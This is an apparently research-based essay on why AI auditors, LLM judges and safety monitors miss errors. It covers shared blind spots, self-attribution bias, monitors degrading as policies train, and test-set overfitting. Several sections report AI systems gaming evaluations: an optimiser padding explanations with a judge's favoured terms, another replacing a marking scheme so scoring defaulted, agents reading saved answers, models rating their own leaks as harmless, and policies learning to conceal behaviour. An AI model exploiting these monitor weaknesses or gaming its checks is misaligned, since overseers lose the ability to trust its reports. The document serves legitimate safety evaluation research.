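| Developer, among frontier models | Correlation of 0.42 across developers, 0.40 within one (Hossain and colleagues) |
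| Capability | Correlation of 0.07 between frontier and small open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Kind of model | Language models repeated 86–96% of decision models' most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) |

Changing the model helps more than changing the prompt. Scarinci and colleagues found that three judges from different model families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. But among the strongest models, using ones from different companies helps very little.

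The figure for capability makes weaker judges look more useful than they are. A judge that tossed a coin would have no correlation with any other judge. The small models in Hossain and colleagues' comparison were wrong about 34% of the time. With a correlation of 0.07, such a judge would be wrong on roughly 45% of a frontier judge's errors and catch the other 55%. A second frontier judge would catch 40%, and the coin would catch 50%. The small model would also dispute about a third of the verdicts that the frontier judge got right.

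Mixed panels gave uneven results for the same reason. On general chatbot answers, a panel of six frontier and five small judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different developers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences collected for safety training, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

That dataset is the closest any of these studies comes to a safety audit, and the three frontier judges' errors were just as strongly correlated there, at 0.60. The evidence is still indirect, because none of these experiments compared learned simulators. Choosing between two chatbot answers or among exam options is a different task from predicting whether a robot will drop a glass, and people disagree far more about answers than about whether a glass broke. A developer with two simulators could run both on recorded failures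 that the first one missed and count how many the second one catches.

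## Can a model find its own mistakes?

A developer would have less need for a second model if the first could detect its own errors. The cautious methods described earlier, which use a penalty, a halt state or a safety filter, help only if the world model's uncertainty estimate rises when its predictions are wrong. A developer who has a language model review its own code relies on a similar ability.

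### A car in a slippery zone

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests several safety filters on a simulated car whose world model is out of date. The model learned from 1,500 drives on ordinary ground. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast, without updating the model.

UNISafe is the filter that treats a prediction as dangerous when several networks disagree about it. Its uncertainty score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The networks had all learned from drives at the old speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

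A filter called ACoFi instead uses a value function, which estimates how safe the car can stay from a given situation. If the same function's estimate at the next moment shows that the previous one was too high, ACoFi requires a larger safety margin. But this value function had learned inside the faulty world model. For several steps after the car entered the zone, the car was getting safer according to the function's estimates, so ACoFi's warning score stayed at zero and the car crashed.

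Cao and Bansal's own filter compares predictions with camera images. At each step, the world model predicts ẑ, a compressed description of the next scene. When the next image arrives, the model's encoder uses it to compute a corrected description, z. The filter measures the distance between the two, e = |z − ẑ|. This distance rose sharply in the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

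### Turning prediction errors into caution

Like the older filter by Nakamura and colleagues, this one uses a function V(z) that is negative when the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. The older filter calculates V only for the scene that the model predicts next. Cao and Bansal's filter searches for the lowest V among all scenes within some radius of that prediction:

V̄ = min V(z), over all z with |z − ẑ| ≤ min(q, q_max).

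If V̄ is at or below a threshold, a backup policy takes over and moves the robot to safety.

The radius q depends on the errors observed so far in the run. With Cao and Bansal's settings for a robot arm, the filter aims for a radius that one error in five exceeds, which is the 80th percentile of past errors. It raises the percentile by 4 points after each error that exceeds the radius and lowers it by 1 point after each error that doesn't, so the search widens quickly after a few bad predictions and narrows slowly after good ones. These steps balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

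The cap, q_max, comes from earlier calibration runs. The filter starts each run at the cap because it has no errors to use yet. It never searches beyond the cap because distant values of z may not match any physically possible scene.

The paper proves a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. With the arm's settings, if a run resembles the calibration runs, there is a 95% probability that the share of such steps is at most 0.3 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. This limit is weak, at 47% for a run of 100 steps, and it applies to prediction errors, not accidents. The filter's interventions can also make a run unlike the calibration runs, in which case the limit may not hold.

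### Results with a robot arm

In a second simulation, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the world model had only the errors left over from ordinary training, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures, and its success rate was similar to the others'.

The researchers then made the predictions worse by doubling or halving the time each prediction covered, or by giving the model camera images that were two or four steps old. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished. It classified so many scenes as unfamiliar that it kept handing control to the backup policy, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most tasks and had far fewer failures than ACoFi or the older filter. It also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the arm's main policy had never learned to continue after an interruption.

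Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure, since the robot can still try again. By that standard UNISafe arguably did best in this test, but it stalled so often that few people would want a robot that used it.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each filter under each of three conditions, 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have missed. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, but the other two mostly failed. Disagreement between networks can reveal unfamiliar actions like this jerk.

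The last condition gave the model camera images about two-thirds of a second (ten steps) old. The new filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best. The old images were probably normal inputs for UNISafe's networks, so the networks' predictions agreed. UNISafe also could not stall in these tests, because the arm was replaying fixed movements.

The new filter, which compares predictions with camera images, takes about 40 milliseconds per step. That is longer than the 17 or 18 the other filters take, but within the 67 the arm's controller allows. The filter can react only after at least one prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the vase is already falling. The encoder that interprets the images is also part of the world model, so if it cannot register ice on a ramp, z and ẑ may match even while the robot is sliding.

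This kind of check suits a monitor much better than a simulated audit, because a developer who certifies a policy inside a simulator has no real camera images to compare with the model's predictions.

### Imagined runs that drift back to the familiar

Without camera images, a simulated audit has to rely on the model's own uncertainty. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested how well that works over a long imagined run. They used the type of world model found in Dreamer, a popular method for training policies from camera images, on four simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure run. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five additional networks that each predicted the next compressed state.

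The researchers had the model predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting points, then ran the same actions in the physics simulator to see where the body would actually go. The error in the predicted body position kept growing in both cases. Uncertainty, however, stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it was high at first but soon fell to the same low level.

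Berger and colleagues think the imagined run drifts towards states that were common in the training data. Suppose a running robot stumbles. The model may predict that it returns to an ordinary stride within a few steps, when the real robot has fallen. All five networks were trained on thousands of ordinary strides, so they agree about what follows one, and they may be right. Their disagreement measures how uncertain the predictions from the imagined state are, but it doesn't measure whether the robot would have reached that state.

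World models that predict joint positions and speeds directly tend to behave differently. Their predictions usually become unstable in situations unlike their training data, and disagreement rises along with the error. Yu and colleagues' uncertainty penalty, MOPO, worked with models of this sort, so its results may not carry over to models that learn compressed states from images.

The drift also seems to make the predicted rewards too high. The researchers compared the model's predicted rewards with those the same actions earned in the physics simulator, using 1,000 random starting points for each trained model, and found that the model consistently overestimated them. This is probably because much of its data came from a policy that had become good at the task, so the familiar states were mostly ones that earn high rewards. When a new camera image corrected the model at every step, its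 reward predictions were accurate.

Dreamer trains its policies on imagined runs without such corrections. An audit using the same kind of run would overrate the policy for the same reason training did, and low uncertainty would make the score look trustworthy.

The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the growing errors. It comes from plots that reduce the compressed states to two dimensions, and Berger and colleagues call these findings observations, not definitive results. They suspect the drift is caused by how such models compress images. If so, a better measure of uncertainty would not be enough to fix it.

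### Why agreement cannot expose a shared error

There is a more general reason why internal signals fall short, and it applies to panels of judges as well as to networks inside a world model. Let an answer have true quality q, and let judge j give it the score

r(j) = q + e(j),

where e(j) is that judge's error. Now take any number h, and imagine that the true quality is q + h and that every judge's error is e(j) − h. The scores become

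(q + h) + (e(j) − h) = q + e(j) = r(j),

exactly as before. Anything that a developer could calculate from the scores, including how much the judges disagree, is therefore the same in both cases. Disagreement depends on the differences between scores, and an error common to all the judges cancels out of every difference.

Afrin and Shihab prove this for an error h that averages zero and varies from answer to answer, as an exploitable bias does. They conclude that nobody can identify such an error without an external anchor or further assumptions about the judges.

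In the slippery zone, for example, if every network predicts that the car will move 1 metre and it moves 1.5, each is wrong by half a metre, but their disagreement is zero.

Low disagreement can even accompany the less accurate panel. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all unrelated to one another. For a panel of J judges, the average score has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J. Here are two panels of five judges who mark out of 100:

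| | Spread of shared error | Spread of individual errors | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 10 points | 2 points | 1.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Panel B | 0 | 10 points | 8.9 points | 4.5 points |

Panel A looks far more reliable, but its average is more than twice as far from the truth.

*Position*, a 2026 paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, describes a related problem with networks that predict a range of outcomes. If a network has an unaccounted-for systematic error, the usual methods tend to treat part of that error as randomness in the world, and so they understate how much the model does not know. UNISafe's measure subtracts the randomness that each network predicts, so it could discard the part of the estimate that reflects such an error.

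An external anchor can have its own errors. Researchers often use a stronger judge's scores in place of the true quality, but Afrin and Shihab show that noise in those scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. If the panel's shared error has a variance of 25 and the stronger judge's noise has a variance of 16, the shared error will appear to have a variance of 41.

A second anchor can solve this if its noise is unrelated to the first anchor's and to the panel's errors. The developer measures the panel's errors against each anchor separately, then calculates the covariance of the two sets of results. The anchors' noise cancels, which leaves 25. But this condition is hard to meet. When Afrin and Shihab tried two learned anchors from different model families, the anchors' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Where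 an exact test exists, it makes a better anchor than a second judge.

### A language model reviewing its own work

Language models have another difficulty, which depends on where in a conversation the work appears. Coding agents often write a change to a program and then review it, so that a developer can decide whether to accept it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on tasks of this kind. They kept the work the same and changed only how they presented it for review:

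- in a fresh conversation, as something the user had supplied;
- as the model's own earlier turn, with the user now asking for a rating;
- in a single response, where the model wrote the code and then rated it.

In one experiment, GPT-5 fixed bugs in real software projects and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. The score was the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's fixes, in a conversation arranged as though Claude had written them.

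| Where the code appeared | GPT-5 rating its own code | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | Not given |
| Earlier turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same response | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. When it rated code within the same response that contained the code, it put about 11 in 100 in the wrong order. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for broken code, which is the code a reviewer most needs to rate correctly.

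Khullar and colleagues found similar effects in safety tests. In some of the software projects, planted comments led the model to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting change when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In another test, models handled a company's email and sometimes leaked confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 occasionally rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but rated the same leak 0 when it had just taken that action itself. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

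Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code typically changed the score it gave by less than half a point out of ten. Letting it reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias seems to arise mainly when the model has just produced the work, although its cause is still unknown.

This makes the bias easy to miss, because developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. The right-hand column of the table shows such a test. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on it, in the same conversation formats in which it scored 0.92 and 0.89 on its own code. A developer who chose an alarm threshold from that test would overestimate how much the monitor catches in use. The bias can still appear on fixed examples, as it did in tests with prewritten scenarios in which a model operates a computer.

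Khullar and colleagues say that developers can avoid these failures fairly easily by moving the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. Asking a follow-up question in the old conversation is simpler and takes less computation, because the model can reuse earlier results. Training may also help. DeepSeek trained its proof-writing model with rewards for accurate grades, then had it grade each proof in the same response that contained the proof.

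A fresh conversation removes the bias but gives the model no new knowledge. If a model does not know that a library function is unsafe, it will write code that uses the function and approve that code in any conversation. The tests were also short and fairly artificial, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

A judge might also favour its own output in a fresh conversation that doesn't indicate who wrote it. Researchers call this *self-preference*, and they disagree about how much of it is real.

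*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early findings. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models favoured their own text, and that the models best at recognising their own text favoured it most. Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation the same year, which is that judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text usually is.

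Later studies questioned whether self-preference was a bias at all. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong judges often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. This is reassuring about the average case but less so about blind spots. Khullar and colleagues cite the same study as finding that self-preference causes the most trouble when the judge's own answer is wrong.

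Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. A judge often chooses arbitrarily when a question is hard for it, and some of those choices happen to favour its own answer. According to Chae and colleagues, this explains almost 90% of the measured effect. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, says the same study found that about half of the previously reported cases survive a stricter test. Both could be right, since one concerns the size of the effect and the other the number of cases.

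Chae and colleagues tried to remove writing style from the question. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients, such as events or characters, from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores.

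Most of this self-preference disappeared when the researchers allowed for some models making better selections and some judges scoring more generously. The remaining preference was 0.18 points, or 0.003 points without the two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. However, a model's choice of ingredients is harder to recognise than its prose, so a judge that recognises its own prose might still favour it.

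When Chae and colleagues labelled the selections, the judges did show a bias. They scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the selection to another language model, whether or not the label was true. That shift is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. Khullar and colleagues found a similar effect of half a point out of ten, or 5%. They concluded that such statements hardly matter because they were comparing this effect with the much larger one of placing the work in the model's own turn.

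In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered scores for feasibility.

Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five language models each described the same products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person. They strongly favoured the model-written text. Depending on the judge, they picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, whereas people picked them 36% of the time.

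If models favour their own writing, each judge should choose its own descriptions more often than it chooses other models' descriptions. Each of the five models wrote descriptions and judged those of all five, so a popular writer or a generous judge does not distort the average. Across nearly 22,000 choices, the average preference for a judge's own text was only 1.9 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, Żatuchin calculated this preference for all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five writers. In 17 of them it was at least as large as in the true matching, so the result is consistent with no self-preference.

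The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 3 points or less. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says the answer to this question matters to that business. Other studies that Żatuchin reviews found that judges favour models from their own family by 3 to 12 points. This experiment could not properly test for that because only two of its models shared a developer.

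For an auditor, a bias that models share is in some ways worse than a judge's bias toward its own writing. Replacing the judge with another company's model would remove the judge's bias toward its own writing, but not a preference that both models have for model-written text. That preference is a common-mode error, so a panel of models could all make it and their agreement would not reveal it.

Models can be judged by a standard from outside them, such as what people expect of one another's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. This takes more work than most standard benchmarks do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later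 round, all six models fell short of that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

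## Does an auditor stay independent once its verdicts guide training?

A developer who finds an auditor with different blind spots will want to act on what it reports. In the delivery-robot example, training left 10 hazards, and a separate auditor whose misses were unrelated to the trainer's found 9 of them on average. Suppose the developer repairs those 9 and runs the audit again. The auditor now reports no hazards, but one remains that neither model can detect. The repairs were worth making because they reduced the hazards from 10 to 1, but the second audit shows only that they worked.

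Repair is one of four routes by which an auditor's verdicts can reach a policy:

- The developer uses the auditor's score as a training reward.
- The developer saves many checkpoints and releases the one that the auditor scores highest.
- The developer repairs the faults that the auditor reports and leaves the rest of the policy alone.
- Staff see the audit results after each training run and adjust the data, the reward or the settings until the results improve.

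On every route, the faults the auditor misses are the most likely to survive. This happens fastest when the score is used as a reward, because the auditor then becomes a second trainer and the policy can overoptimise it as it would any other reward model. Penalising whatever a monitor detects can also teach a policy to conceal bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Tuning by staff is the easiest route to overlook, because no code connects the audit to the policy.

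### A safer driver in a more dangerous car

A monitor can become less effective even when nobody trains on its verdicts. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed this with a simulated car. A neural network controller learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The monitor was a program with no learned parts. It used a laser scanner, which the controller did not have, to estimate the distance and speed of objects ahead, and it braked hard if a crash seemed close.

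The researchers saved five versions of the controller during training and gave each the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. They then replayed the trips with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but never cause one. Averaged over the four levels of traffic, the results were:

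| Version of the controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

Between versions 2 and 5, the controller's crash rate without the monitor fell by 31%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose by 13%. The rate with the monitor rose at every traffic level, by 4% in ordinary traffic and by 18% with twice as many vehicles. The monitor prevented about 0.45 crashes per km with version 2 and 0.24 with version 5. So the extra training mainly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and added a few that the monitor could not prevent.

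The monitor's success rate with one controller does not reliably apply to later versions. Applying version 2's rate to version 5 predicts 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the true figure of 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the controller and monitor together after every change, which is much more work than measuring the rate once. Littlewood and Rushby's formula avoids this retesting because it uses the probability that the monitor is perfect, and a perfect monitor works with any controller. This monitor missed at least a quarter of the crashes, so its probability of being perfect is zero and the formula would assign it no safety benefit.

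The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how often. The researchers trained only one controller, and even its best version crashed about once every 2.4 km without the monitor. Nobody seems to have published a replication. The researchers also left open whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make the loss worse. A direct test would be to train a policy against one of several auditors and measure how much worse the others become at catching the remaining failures.

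### Choosing among checkpoints

Shah and colleagues see a risk that checkpoint selection could favour a checkpoint that is better at hiding bad behaviour. They expect, without having measured it, that the effect will be minor in practice and that the safety benefits will outweigh it.

There are good reasons to think that using an auditor to choose between checkpoints is safer than training against it. Choosing one of 32 checkpoints passes at most five bits of information from the auditor to the policy, as much as five yes-or-no answers, while reinforcement learning against the auditor can pass on a score for every attempt. Selection also cannot create a fault that training did not produce. If checkpoints with more visible faults also tend to have more hidden ones, choosing the checkpoint with the fewest visible faults tends to reduce both. If the two are unrelated, the chosen checkpoint should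 have about an average number of hidden faults. Selection makes hidden faults worse only when checkpoints with fewer visible faults tend to have more hidden ones.

The simulated car shows a mild form of that problem. A developer who chose the controller that needed the fewest monitor interventions per km would have picked version 5. With the monitor on, version 2 was the safest of the five, but version 5 was second.

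It also matters what the developer does with a policy that fails the audit. Suppose half of all training runs produce a safe policy, and the auditor passes every safe policy and 20% of unsafe ones. The share of passing policies that are safe is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%.

If the developer discards each failed policy and starts a fresh run, the share of passing policies that are safe stays at 83%, however many runs it takes. If the developer instead keeps training a failed policy until it passes, every policy eventually passes. In the worst case, the extra training teaches the unsafe ones to pass without making them safe, and only 50% of passing policies are safe.

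Starting again is expensive, and the calculation assumes that the developer doesn't use the audit results to design the next run. Starting again also requires a reasonably good auditor. If 1% of runs produce a safe policy and the auditor passes unsafe policies half as often as safe ones, only about 2% of the policies that pass are safe.

### How a test wears out

Staff who repeatedly tune a system against the same test face an old statistical problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases. Each case had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random from two equally likely options, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

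A hypothetical analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and keeps those that correlate in the same direction in the test data. The analyst then combines 500 of them into a single prediction, which scores over 63% on the test data although its true accuracy is 50%.

A rough calculation shows where the 63% comes from. An attribute counts as correlated if its correlation is more than one standard error from zero. By chance, 32% of the attributes pass in the training data, and 16% of those pass in the same direction in the test data, which leaves about 500. In the test data, each of these leans towards the right label by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 0.015 when the attribute's standard deviation is 1. The sum of 500 of them has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. A normally distributed quantity with that mean and standard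 deviation is positive about 63% of the time.

The analyst learned a little from each check about the chance patterns in that particular test set, and built the final prediction entirely from those patterns. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) cites a real example of the same problem from Kaggle, a company that runs data-analysis competitions. Kaggle scores entries on one hidden test set during a competition and on an unused one at the end. Comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting to the first set.

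One of the arguments in the 2015 paper shows how quickly a test can lose its value. Let β be the chance that the test overrates a model by more than some margin, when staff chose that model without seeing any test results. After k yes-or-no answers from the test, staff could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sets of answers, each leading to one next model. The chance that the test overrates the model they actually build is therefore at most

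2ᵏ · β.

With 10,000 test cases and a margin of 5 percentage points, β is at most exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.05²) = exp(−50), or about 2 in 10²². Each yes-or-no answer doubles this limit, which reaches about 0.0002 after 60 answers and exceeds 1 after 73, when it no longer guarantees anything. With 1,000 test cases, the limit exceeds 1 after 8 answers. An exact score raises the limit much faster than a yes or no, because a score out of 10,000 carries about 13 bits. These are worst-case limits, and most teams will probably overfit much more slowly.

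Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a test that reveals as little as possible. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close (within about 4 points in the experiment), it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added, and after doing so a fixed number of times, it stops answering. The comparison also contains noise, so the analyst cannot work out the exact threshold. On the coin-toss data, this prevented the overfitting, but the reported accuracies could be wrong by up to about 4 points.

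Noise helps because it hides the quirks of individual test cases while preserving the overall score. According to the 2014 paper, a test set that gives exact answers must grow in proportion to the number of adaptive questions. With independent noise added to each answer, it only needs to grow roughly with the square root of that number, so a test set ten times as large can answer about a hundred times as many questions. Thresholdout can answer far more, provided few of the questions reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that releases only yes-or-no answers.

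These guarantees cover errors from the chance selection of test cases, but not bias in the judge that grades them. Giving fewer and less detailed answers should slow down anyone learning what the judge rewards, but the theorems don't limit how much harm that learning can do. Fresh prompts fix the problem of an overused test set, but only a different judge or an external reference can expose the judge's bias.

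### An optimiser that copied its judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve themselves by rewriting prompts, mostly for contract review. A language model, the optimiser, edits another model's instructions, and the system keeps the edits that raise its score. No model's weights change, so the judge influences the result only through selection and repair.

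One judge compared an agent's explanations of faulty contract clauses with explanations written by human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms, and the optimiser exploited this by making the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding faulty clauses.

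Repairing a reported fault made the agent worse when the report was false. Because of a data-processing error, the answer key listed a contract as compliant although the contract lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge marked this as a mistake. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

In an early prototype that was tuning a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole marking scheme with a placeholder, and the scoring software could no longer read the judge's output. The software gave 3 out of 5 whenever it could not read a score. A constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the original judge's marks, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the broken prompt. A person found the problem later.

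Wahi's later attempts to tune that judge show how a small test set can mislead. The tuned judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, it matched about 41% of the other 39. The starting prompt had matched 46.3% of the full set, so tuning produced a net gain of three directories.

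Overfitting may not explain the whole gap between 80% and 51.9%. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated to agree with them scored the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this treats a language model as ground truth, which the paper argues against.

Wahi now splits each set of 20 or more cases once, at the start, and holds nothing back from smaller sets. The optimiser never sees the held-out cases, and the coordinating program extracts only their overall pass rate. On the largest set, one round of tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but the held-out gain is just two cases, and rerunning an unchanged system could shift a result by one case.

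Wahi also plants a case that no honest analysis could pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from an accident in which some early agents could read saved answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 contracts, including one case whose official answer was nonsense. Without access to the answers, the same system scored 68.1%. A planted case is a good defence against leaked answers, but it cannot reveal a blind spot that the agent and judge share.

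### What developers keep out of training

Some recent experiments keep their auditors out of both training and checkpoint selection. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models to reason in a way that monitors can follow. One frozen judge helps supply the reward, and the researchers choose checkpoints by that reward on held-out examples. Three other monitors then evaluate the chosen checkpoint. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compares training methods on two measures. For each method, the researchers use one measure to choose checkpoints and only record the other.

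AI companies publish less about such separation. According to Google DeepMind's 2026 model card for *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, specialist red teams work outside the model's development team and pass high-level findings back to it. This limits what the developers learn about individual tests, though even a general finding can guide a fix. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure computing to keep test questions from the model's developer. This should prevent training on the questions, but a developer who sees the scores can still tune the model to raise them.

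Developers also use audit results for repairs. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports some weaknesses in child safety. It largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions in its Claude app, and is working to address them in training future models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes its findings as a guide to releasing future models and designing their safeguards. If the next model passes the same tests, that will be weaker evidence of safety than passing new ones.

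Holding every test back from training would waste useful information. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that some measures of good behaviour are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing. The measures a developer leaves out of training determine how well it can evaluate the result.

Developers can accidentally break even a deliberate separation. Several try to keep a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), out of its training rewards so that monitors can rely on it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, discusses a series of errors that Anthropic has admitted. One exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.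 Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reading this reasoning, but warns that future models could inherit misleading reasoning if developers use the affected models to start training them.

OpenAI made a similar mistake, accidentally grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this training was unlikely to have substantially affected how well monitors could read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agrees. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have raised about deploying the affected models.
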